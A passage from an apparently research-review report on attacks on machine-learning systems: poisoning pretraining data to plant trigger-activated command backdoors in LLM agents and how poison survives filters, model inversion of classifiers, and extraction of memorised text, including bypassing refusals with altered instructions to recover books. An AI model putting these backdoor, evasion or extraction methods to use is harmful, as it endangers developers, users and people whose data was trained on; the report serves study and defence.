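The poison caused these results. Models that Hu and colleagues trained without it never produced the command, and after post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. But the averages combine runs with very different results. For the 1.7B model with the ordinary string, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% depending on the seed.

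Post-training made the backdoor easier to see. Right after pretraining, the 4B model with the rare string gave the command at least once on only 0.4% of prompts, because it had not yet learned the format of agent requests. The figure rose to 13.1% after instruction tuning and changed only modestly in the two later stages. A team could therefore test the pretrained model, find nothing, and still end up with a backdoored agent. Ordinary capability tests would not reveal the backdoor either, because the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones.

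### One attempt or thirty-two

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)³²

For the 4B model with the rare string, p is 0.018 and the formula gives 44%, but Hu and colleagues measured 10.5%. For the 1.7B model with the ordinary string, the formula gives 97.5%, but they measured 51.9%. The formula's estimates are too high because successes cluster in certain prompts and training runs. The rare string never worked on about nine in ten prompts, and on the rest it worked in about 17% of attempts (1.8% divided by 10.5%).

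Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but their test repeats the same prompt 32 times, whereas real users send different ones. If an agent with an average success rate of 1.8% received 32 different requests at random, all containing the trigger, the formula would apply and the attacker would have a 44% chance of at least one success. The risk from a single request would be 1.8%. Testers who report a success rate over repeated attempts should therefore say what they repeated.

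### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The results in the table come from a new kind of poisoned document, which states the link between trigger and command in the style of ordinary technical prose. In earlier work, including that of Zhang and colleagues, most poisoned documents imitated conversations in which the bad behaviour took place. Hu and colleagues compared the new documents with conversational ones, which were transcripts of an agent that encountered the trigger and ran the command.

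Stating the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. In the 4B model, stating it produced at least one success on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary string, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which thousands of clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. They suggest that a stated rule works more like knowledge about the world, and that post-training may teach the agent to use tools without correcting that knowledge. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that the ordinary-string trigger worked just as well with file paths that were not in the poison, so the models had learned a general rule about such paths.

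A corpus filter that looks for planted chat transcripts would therefore catch the weaker poison but miss the stronger kind. The failure of Zhang and colleagues' harmful-request attack is also less reassuring, because they wrote that poison as conversations.

### Do larger models need more poison or less?

Souly and colleagues found that poisoning models of any size took about the same number of poisoned documents, while Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose steeply with model size. These findings are compatible because Souly and colleagues enlarged the model and the corpus together. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues changed only the size of the model, keeping the corpus and the amount of poison the same for all three models.

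If a larger model learns more from each poisoned document, and extra clean text slightly weakens the effect, the two could cancel out when model and corpus grow together. Souly and colleagues suggest something like this. But they also varied the corpus size fourfold while keeping the model the same size, and that made little difference, so there may be little dilution for a larger model to offset. The fact that gibberish is easy to learn may matter more. If 250 documents are plenty even for the smallest model, a larger one has little room to do better, whereas it has a lot of room to do better at reproducing an exact command after three further stages of training.

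Hu and colleagues trained extra models that could have settled this, increasing the corpus size with model size while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-attempt success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied so much between seeds in the main experiment that these runs support neither a constant count nor a steady rise.

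The extra runs show that 250 documents are not always enough. Hu and colleagues had no successes in five runs with 250 documents, but each document was only about 200 tokens long, so they used about an eighth as much poison as Souly and colleagues. Even 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more tokens than Souly and colleagues' 250, succeeded on no more than 1.4% of prompts. Planting a command that survives the whole pipeline seems to take far more poison than planting gibberish.

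Evidence from fine-tuning mostly suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Every model received the same sets, so neither the number nor the share of harmful examples varied with model size. Larger models learned significantly more of the harmful behaviour from answers to dangerous questions and from politically biased text. If the logarithm in their regression is natural, a tenfold increase in size added about 0.15 to the harmfulness score for dangerous questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend was similar for a backdoor that inserted flaws into code in a certain year, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The trend was reversed in Google's Gemma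 2 family, perhaps because its smallest model was unusually easy to poison.

A more recent experiment found the opposite trend after post-training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included 0.1% poison favouring one brand over a rival. Before post-training, the poison raised the rate at which the models preferred that brand by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean instruction tuning, the rise was 7.4 points in the smallest model but only 2.6 in the largest, even though the largest was trained on more poison in total. These models are small, and the rest of the corpus also influences a preference between two well-known brands, whereas it contains no competing text about a secret trigger. Size seems to help only some kinds of poison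 survive, so testers can't assume that a large model is safer or more vulnerable without testing for the behaviour they are worried about.

### How an outsider gets data into training

Outsiders can reach training data most easily through the open web. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues build on, described two methods. An attacker can edit Wikipedia shortly before one of its regular snapshots, so that the snapshot contains the edit even if volunteers soon undo it. An attacker can also buy an expired domain listed in a dataset that consists of web addresses, and so control what developers later download from that domain.

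Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would be 0.27% of the training corpus for OLMo, an openly documented model, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of its text. Newer corpora rely on Wikipedia much less. According to Graf and colleagues, it provides only 0.067% of the documents in the open corpus Dolma 3, so the same attack would reach about 0.004% of them. Shares of documents and tokens aren't directly comparable, but this is still well above the 0.00016% of tokens that was enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish.

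Post-training data is harder to reach. Contractors write some of it, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate them, though few researchers have studied how practical this would be. Developers also train agents on records of other agents using live websites, which gives the owners of those sites some influence over the training data.

An attacker can also publish a poisoned dataset or checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) that developers choose to use. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from November, discusses how either can lead to the attacker's code running on a victim's machine. A checkpoint can be harmful without any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons.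 Microsoft also found that frontier agents can detect such edits because the altered weights look anomalous. If the bank in the earlier example downloads its base model, checking the source of its training text will not protect it from a harmful checkpoint.

### Would the poison get through?

In most of these experiments, researchers inserted poisoned text directly into the corpus at random positions. A real attacker's text has to survive crawling, text extraction and several filters, and what remains may end up bunched together or early in training. The laboratory results could therefore make poisoning look easier than it is.

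Graf and colleagues tried to measure how much would get through. They looked at comments that strangers can post on other people's websites and estimated

P(in the corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

In a sample of 181,857 web pages, 3.4% had comments. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into saved copies of such pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would therefore have to attempt about 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting.

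That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 surviving comments would contain only a few per cent as much poison as 250 of those documents. Graf and colleagues also simulated the posting to avoid harming real websites, so they did not test the sites' defences against spam, and they used only one developer's filters. Their method can also rule out some routes, such as automated advertisements, where poison would have almost no chance of surviving because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

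Filters judge whether text looks well written, which is a poor guide to whether it is poisoned. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared published sets of poison with clean versions of the same data and found that the shares of poisoned and clean data that survived filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points across several pipelines. Moderation of fine-tuning data can also miss poison. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's system rejected a set of disguised harmful examples submitted alone but accepted the set when it made up 2% of an otherwise harmless dataset. After fine-tuning on the mixed dataset, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful test requests, down from 94%.

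The objection that filters would catch poisoned data is strongest for gibberish attacks, which also have the best evidence that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough. A perplexity filter can detect gibberish, although *Anti-AI in the Wild* notes that published pipelines don't include one. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Poison written in plausible prose would probably get through more easily, but researchers know less about how much of it an attacker would need.

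There is less evidence on how the position of poisoned documents in the training data affects the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' experiments with Pythia suggest that moderate clustering makes little difference, but that a long stretch of clean text after the last poisoned document weakens the backdoor. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase that favours high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how this phase affects poisoning. None of these studies followed poisoned text from a live web page into a commercial model.

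### What has happened outside the laboratory

*Anti-AI in the Wild* examined text from Poison Fountain, a real effort by opponents of AI to corrupt what models learn. A widely used quality classifier rated 42.6% of this text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from a raw web crawl. One common filter would therefore not stop the attempt, though there is no evidence here that the text has changed how any model behaves.

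Other real incidents involve related kinds of attack. In *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that two malicious versions of a Microsoft package for building agents had appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub when Python started. "Poisoned" here means that the package contained malware, and the theft didn't depend on a model learning anything. The case is still relevant to checkpoints and datasets because developers often download them from public collections in much the same way.

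Public reports are a poor measure of how often training-data attacks succeed, because a working backdoor can go unnoticed. Stolen credentials, by contrast, leave traces that investigators know how to look for.

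## How can private training data be inferred from a classifier's outputs?

Unlike poisoning, model inversion starts with a finished model and infers its training data. In the attack on the bank's loan classifier, an outsider tries different incomes for a customer to see which best fits her repayment record. Researchers first tried this method on medical data.

### Guessing a gene from a dose

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion, using models that predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers often publish dosing models but keep the patient records private, so the researchers tested whether an attacker could infer a patient's variants of these genes from a published model. They trained a linear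 regression model on 2,644 patients and held back another 853. This model predicts a number, but the same reasoning works for classifiers.

Their attacker can query the model and knows the patient's stable dose and some background details, such as age, race, height and weight. The attacker also knows how common each version of the gene is and how large the model's errors tend to be. For each version v of the gene, the attacker calculates

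score(v) = P(v) × π(y, f(x, v))

and picks the version with the highest score. P(v) is the share of patients with that version. The model predicts the dose f(x, v) for someone with the known details x and gene version v, and y is the dose the patient really takes. π(y, y′) measures how likely a real dose of y is when the model predicts y′. If other details are missing too, the attacker adds up the scores over all their possible values, weighted by how common each value is.

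In this invented example, a patient takes 21 mg a week and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. The "fit" column gives the height of the curve relative to its peak.

| VKORC1 version | Share of patients | Predicted dose | Fit with 21 mg | Score | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 40% | 42 mg | 0.110 | 0.044 | 9% |
| A/G | 35% | 32 mg | 0.546 | 0.191 | 39% |
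| A/A | 25% | 22 mg | 0.995 | 0.249 | 51% |

Without the model, the attacker would guess G/G and have a 40% chance of being right. With it, the attacker guesses A/A and has a 51% chance.

In the real data, the attack identified the version of VKORC1 correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common version. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the gene did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common version was right 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the specially trained model improved on that. An attacker can recover a detail only if the attacked model's output contains enough information about it.

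### Searching for a face

An attacker can easily try every version of a gene that has only three, but a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale photograph has 10,000 values to recover. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) extended inversion to models that return confidence scores, including face classifiers. *Warning Signs* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2019) reproduces one of the recovered faces beside a training photograph of the same person. The attacker started with only the person's name and access to a system that returned a confidence score.

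The attack replaces exhaustive testing with a search for an image that the classifier confidently assigns to that name. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey of the field, write the search as

x̂ = arg min over x of L(f(x), y) + λR(x)

Here x is a candidate image and y is the target's name. The loss L is small when the classifier f identifies x as the target with high confidence. R penalizes images that don't look natural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too sharply, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The attacker starts with some image, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, shifts all the pixels slightly in the directions that lower it, and repeats. An attacker with white-box access can calculate these directions exactly, while one with black-box access has to estimate them from how the scores respond to many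 queries.

This worked on shallow networks and greyscale faces. On deeper networks, according to Zhou and colleagues, searching pixel by pixel tends to produce images that score very highly but are unrecognizable. Far more images can score highly than there are photographs of the target, and a simple smoothness rule excludes too few of them.

### Why generative models made the pictures realistic

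From 2020, attackers dealt with this problem by searching only among realistic images. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. The finished generator G turns a list of numbers, w, into a picture. An attacker can train one on public photographs of other people and then look for

w* = arg min over w of −log P(y | G(w)) + λL_prior(w)

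The first term is small when the classifier is confident that the generated face belongs to the target. The second keeps w in the range where the generator produces plausible images. The attacker adjusts w instead of the pixels, so almost every candidate looks like a face. Some attackers avoid a separate search for each person by training another network to turn the classifier's outputs directly into images.

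A generator trained on public photographs of faces will produce a realistic face even if the attack has extracted nothing about the target from the classifier, so testers need a way to check whether the face is the target's.

### A scoring method that counted failures as successes

Researchers usually check whether an attack worked by training a second classifier, the evaluator, on the same private photographs. If the evaluator identifies the reconstructed face as the target, they count the attack as a success. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this method greatly exaggerates the leak. They re-examined 27 attack set-ups by asking an AI model, Gemini 2.0, whether each reconstruction showed the same person as four real photographs of the target. The table gives some of the results, using the attacks' short names.

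| Attack | Private photographs | Images used to train the generator | Success according to the evaluator | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

The cause is a kind of adversarial example, an input that a model assigns to a class when a person would not. The search favors anything that raises the classifier's confidence, including patterns unrelated to the target's appearance. An evaluator trained on the same photographs for the same task tends to respond to the same patterns. Ho and colleagues tested this with the PPA reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. The evaluator still identified 89% of them as the target, although it was a competent face classifier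 that made this mistake with only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers.

On real photographs from FaceScrub, Gemini recognised 93.8% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 4.4% of pairs showing different people. The table's 1.6% result is below that false-match rate, so it provides no evidence that the attack recovered anyone. The 28.4% result is far above it and shows a real leak. Gemini's error rates on generated faces could be different, although Ho and colleagues report that its judgements agree well with people's.

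No attack reached 80% under the new method, but several came close. In those cases, the attacker had trained the generator on CelebA, the same collection that supplied the private photographs. In the PLG-MI rows, success fell by about 25 percentage points when the generator was trained on a different collection. An outsider attacking a company's face classifier may not have a collection that similar to the classifier's training data.

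The scoring errors can also make one model look safer than another when it isn't. Against PPA, the MaxViT classifier appeared about 12 points safer than ResNet18 when the evaluator scored the reconstructions, but 2 points less safe when Gemini judged them. Published claims that a defence lowers inversion success need the same check, because the defence may have changed only how often the evaluator wrongly accepts reconstructions.

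### When the model returns only a decision

Some services return a class label without a confidence score. An attacker can still estimate how far a candidate image is from the class boundary by querying small variations of it. If nearly all of them get the same label, the candidate is probably far from the boundary, and the attacker can move towards regions where this holds. This takes many more queries than an attack that uses scores.

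LOMIA, a 2022 attack on tabular data, uses only the classifier's predicted labels and needs no confidence scores. Suppose a bank's customer repaid her loan, and the attacker submits her record to the bank's classifier with a low, a medium and a high income. If the classifier predicts "will repay" for only one of them, the attacker takes that as her income. The attacker repeats this for many customers, trains a new model on those for whom only one income matched, and uses it to guess the incomes of the rest.

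In *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (2026), Kabir, Sultana and colleagues tested LOMIA against CSMIA, an attack that also uses confidence scores. They compared both with imputation, a standard statistical technique that fills in a missing value from the values around it and needs no access to the target model. The hidden attribute was sex in the hospital data and marital status in the other two datasets, and a random guess would be right half the time.

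| Dataset | Imputation, no model | CSMIA, with scores | LOMIA, decisions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, 2019 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| Adult (older census data) | 66.3% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| Texas hospitals | 69.0% | 68.6% | 70.4% |

LOMIA did better than the attack that had more information, but it beat imputation by only 1 to 4 points. Even that margin may overstate its advantage. Kabir and colleagues sampled two of the datasets so that the hidden attribute correlated strongly with the outcome, because the attacks work well when it does. They also trained the imputation model on data distributed differently from the target's training data, which makes imputation less accurate.

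### A typical face, a hidden detail or an actual record

Researchers call all of these attacks model inversion, but they recover different things. *Black-box Model Inversion Attribute Inference Attacks on Classification Models* (2020) distinguishes inferring a hidden attribute of a known person, as the warfarin attack does, from reconstructing a typical member of a class, as the face attacks do.

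Whether a typical member of a class is private depends on the class. If each class is one person, a typical picture shows what that person looks like. Ho and colleagues also tested PPA on a classifier of dog breeds, where it succeeded 75% of the time as evaluated by Gemini, but a picture of a typical beagle doesn't expose anyone's private information. For the bank's loan classifier, the typical member of the class "will default" is a composite of thousands of customers.

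Saying that an attack recovered an actual training record is a much stronger claim, because a reconstructed face may combine features from dozens of photographs and match none of them. Zhou and colleagues note that inversion usually recovers representative examples, attributes or part of the training set. To claim that they recovered a particular record, testers would have to show that the result matches it more closely than it matches other records of the same person or class.

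### Would the guess have worked anyway?

Warfarin doses depend on the VKORC1 gene in everyone, including people whose records no researcher has seen. An attacker can use a model that has learned this relationship to guess the VKORC1 variant of any patient whose dose is known. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, objected to treating such results as privacy breaches in a 2016 post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) summarizes his position that learning a statistical fact about a population is "science", even if someone can apply it to an individual.

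The warfarin study includes a test of this objection. Fredrikson and colleagues ran the same attack on the held-back patients, whose records were not used in training. The attack predicted VKORC1 only about 3 percentage points more accurately for the training patients. The gap was statistically significant over 100 repeated splits of the data, so the model did leak some information about the patients it was trained on. But the attack was 22 points more accurate than guessing the most common version of the gene, and most of that improvement would also have applied to a patient who had refused to take part.

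Jayaraman and Evans examined the objection more broadly. They trained neural networks on 50,000 records from the 2019 US census or from Texas hospitals and compared published attacks with imputation. On the census data, two attacks that used only the classifier's confidence identified people's race correctly 6% of the time. Guessing the most common race for everybody was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. An attack that multiplied imputation's probability by the classifier's confidence reached 83%, so nearly all of its success came from imputation.

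Overall accuracy can hide a serious risk to a few people, so Jayaraman and Evans also had the attacker pick the 100 patients, out of 10,000, who were most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of all the patients were Hispanic. They varied how many similar records the attacker already had and added a new white-box attack. This attack finds the ten neurons (units inside the network) whose activity correlates most strongly with Hispanic ethnicity in the attacker's own records, then looks at their activity for each target. The black-box and white-box attacks in this table also use imputation.

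| Share of the 100 picks that were correct | 5,000 known records | 500 known records | 50 known records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, no model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

When the attacker had 5,000 records, access to the model made no clear difference. With 50 records, imputation did worse than picking patients at random, while the white-box attacker, who could in effect get the missing statistics from the model, was right half the time.

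Jayaraman and Evans base their main reply to McSherry on this point. In *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, Jayaraman points out that researchers dismiss leaks of population statistics because they assume those statistics are public. The bank's statistics on income and repayment are not public, so releasing its classifier could help an attacker guess the incomes of both customers and strangers. Jayaraman and Evans add that a person harmed by a correct guess doesn't care which kind of leak made it possible. That is true, but the remedy depends on the kind of leak. If the model has only learned statistics, a customer can't protect herself by withdrawing her record, and the bank would have to limit access to the model or what the model reveals.

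The objection is weaker for face recognition. An attacker can't work out what a named stranger looks like from general statistics about faces, and a classifier has no class for her unless it was trained on her photographs. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence that her photographs were used in training, but it doesn't show that the attacker has recovered any particular one.

### With and without the person's record

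To find out whether a person's own record has leaked, testers can make the same inference against two models, one trained with the record and one without it. Everything else should stay the same, including what the attacker knows. The leak from taking part is

P(correct guess | record in training) − P(correct guess | record left out)

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) uses a closely related measure, the attacker's "advantage", and links it to overfitting, where a model fits its training data better than new data.

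Suppose an attacker can correctly guess the income bracket of 40% of the bank's customers from public statistics. Access to a classifier trained without those customers' records raises this to 55%, and access to one trained on them raises it to 58%. Releasing the second classifier therefore exposes a net 18 more customers in every 100, but only 3 of them because their own records were in the training data. Reporting only the 40% and 58% figures would correctly show the danger of releasing the model but mislead readers about the source of the leak.

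Training involves randomness, so comparing one model trained with certain records to one trained without them is not enough to show the effect of removing those records. Jayaraman and Evans found that their white-box attack identified an average of 38.6 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed. After they removed these patients' records and retrained, an average of 23.4 were still exposed, and 10.8 others had become exposed. Removal therefore protected at most about 15 of the 38.6, and the newly exposed patients suggest that retraining alone moves people in and out of the exposed group. Retraining several times with the records left in would have shown how much of the change was due to removal.

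For each of 100 census records, Kabir and colleagues altered the most similar records so that half were of married people and half of single people, then trained a new model. The LOMIA attack guessed the target's marital status correctly in 49 cases and the CSMIA attack in 51, no better than chance. If the models had memorised the targets' own records, changing similar records should not have made the attacks fail. With only 100 cases, though, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points.

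Comparing training patients with held-back patients, as in the warfarin study, takes much less compute because it needs only one model. But it gives only an average, and 3 points on average could mean no leak for most patients and a large one for a few with unusual records. A red team that has the resources to retrain should use them on those unusual records.

### Limiting what the model returns

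*Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu et al., 2024), a survey of more than 130 papers, divides defences into those that change the model's outputs and those that change its training. The simplest defence is to round or hide the confidence scores. Hiding them does not reduce accuracy, since the decisions stay the same, but the bank's staff could no longer tell a borderline applicant from a safe one.

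Hiding the scores also seems to give little protection to records in tables. LOMIA was designed for an attacker who sees only the model's decisions, and in the tests by Kabir and colleagues it did slightly better than CSMIA, which uses scores. An attacker can also use the decisions to train a copy of the model and then study the copy's scores. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) found that such copying can remain a threat when a service leaves out confidence values. Hiding scores does force attackers to send more queries, so it is more useful if the bank also limits and monitors them.

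### Changing how the model learns

Another approach is to train the model so that its outputs depend less on the private details. One method adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_classification + β × I(X; Ŷ)

I(X; Ŷ) is the mutual information between the inputs and the predictions, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and β sets the size of the penalty. The two terms conflict because a useful prediction has to reveal something about the input. Kabir and colleagues tested a version that penalized only information about the sensitive attribute, and only for vulnerable records. It cut both attacks to about 50%, which is chance. But the model's accuracy at its own task fell from 79% to 50% on the census data and from 80% to 50% on the hospital data. Both tasks had two possible answers, so these models did no better than random guessing.

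Their own defence, VESL, reduces accuracy much less. It marks a record as vulnerable if similar records share its sensitive value more often than the dataset as a whole does. It then builds training subsets that balance vulnerable and other records, trains a model on each, and combines the results. In the majority-vote version, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on the census data, 5.4 on Adult and 4.4 on the hospital data. LOMIA's success fell below that of imputation on all three.

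On the census data, LOMIA was right only 35% of the time against the defended model, but because there are only two possible answers, an attacker could reverse every guess and be right 65% of the time. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that 65% is still slightly below what imputation achieves. However, an attacker could combine the reversed guesses with imputation. They did test one attack that combines imputation with confidence scores, and it did no better than imputation alone against the defended model. But that attack treats high confidence as a sign of the right answer, so it couldn't have used a reversed signal. Nobody has yet shown what an attack designed specifically against VESL could achieve.

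Jayaraman and Evans found that differential privacy did not weaken their white-box attacks, because it limits the influence of single records and the attacks relied on patterns across many records.

Kabir and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't poison the training data, reasoning that hospitals and banks don't usually collect it from the public. Fang and colleagues describe an attack on linear regression in which the attacker first adds poisoned records to make the model depend more heavily on the sensitive attribute, then inverts the model. If outsiders can influence any of the bank's records, an inversion test on a model trained only on clean data will therefore understate the risk.

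## What private data can be recovered from a language model, and how is the leak measured?

A language model can leak a training record by writing it out, whereas a classifier returns only a few scores. The bank in the earlier examples trained its chat assistant on old customer conversations. If one of them contained a customer's address, a stranger might get the assistant to produce it. People sometimes call this inversion, but they also use the word for attacks that expose quite different data.

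### Four attacks that people call inversion

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data extraction | Access to the model | Text from the training data |
| Membership inference | A record and access to the model | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Prompt recovery | Text the model wrote after reading a hidden prompt | The hidden prompt |
| Embedding inversion | The embedding of a text | The text itself |

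Extraction and membership inference expose training data. Prompt recovery and embedding inversion expose what someone is giving the system now or has stored in it, and they work even if the training data contained nothing private.

An attacker can recover a hidden prompt because each token a model writes depends on all the text before it, including instructions the user can't see. Sometimes the attacker can get those instructions by asking for them. Otherwise, the attacker can collect many outputs and look for a prompt that could have produced them. If a bank's software adds a customer's account details to the hidden prompt, those details can leak too.

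An attacker who steals an embedding v, the numerical form of a text in an assistant's search index, can look for

x̂ = arg min over x of ‖e(x) − v‖²

where e(x) is the embedding of a candidate text x. As in the search for a face, the attacker keeps revising a guess, here until its embedding is close to v. Zhou and colleagues note that inversion is harder to set up for text than for images in one respect, because the attacker has to get from continuous numbers to separate words. A bank that stores embeddings of customers' messages should still protect them as carefully as the messages.

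### What makes a model memorise a passage

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that particular passage and not just the general patterns that make it likely. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. Cooper (2026) stresses in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the two differ, since a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

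Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more training text when the model is larger, the passage appears more often in the training data, or the prompt contains more context. Each relationship is log-linear, so a tenfold increase in the number of copies, for example, has roughly the same effect whatever the starting number. Each extra copy trains the model again towards the same continuation, and a larger model has more room to store it. A longer prompt helps to single out one passage among many similar ones.

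*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that near-copies also cause memorisation, so removing exact duplicates from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. There is also no known safe number of copies. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction rose sharply with repetition, but the point where this happened varied substantially between models and even between training runs.

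*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) adds rare and unique sequences to the list of risks, which is compatible with the finding about repetition. A random account number follows no general pattern, so a model can only get better at predicting it by storing it.

### From GPT-2 to whole novels

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce people's contact details. The researchers prompted it with short strings from the internet, then searched Google by hand for the output. They confirmed the extraction of only about 0.00001% of the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, raised the possibility that models had been leaking far more than anyone could verify. Nasr's team automated the check by searching large datasets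 for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. They also got ChatGPT to leak training text with a repetitive request unrelated to that text.

Commercial models have since leaked much longer passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Two models complied. The other two refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the book's order. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

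| Model | Attempts to get past the refusal | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. Most of their runs on other books recovered 10% or less. The procedure also failed, as expected, on a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs. Models with public weights can leak just as much. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes an attack that recovered nearly all of the same Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B.

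*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that models reproduced more of a book the more ratings it had on Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the web, while the bank's transcript of one conversation may appear in the training data only once. The book results show that models can store long texts almost exactly and that refusals don't reliably protect them, but they are weak evidence of how often a private record would leak.

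### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A model can reproduce a short training passage just because the passage is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. An earlier method searched for a prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. The same method also made the model produce a statement that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

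They propose comparing each passage with similar passages that the model can't have seen. The score of a passage is the probability the model gives to its exact wording after a given prompt. With N unseen passages for comparison, they calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means that hardly any unseen text is as easy for the model to produce as the passage being tested. Testers set the threshold for p in advance, which limits how often they wrongly call an unseen passage memorised.

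Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from later entries. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue the text. With 10-token continuations, the model exactly matched 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so prediction alone would account for about a quarter of the apparent leak. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one unseen passage that the model matched was found to contain training text. This supports the field's usual minimum of 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

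### Does fine-tuning bring memorised text back?

The minimum length matters in a dispute about refusals. Liu's team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. They gave the models summaries of passages from books outside the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs for each passage. The team reports that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book.

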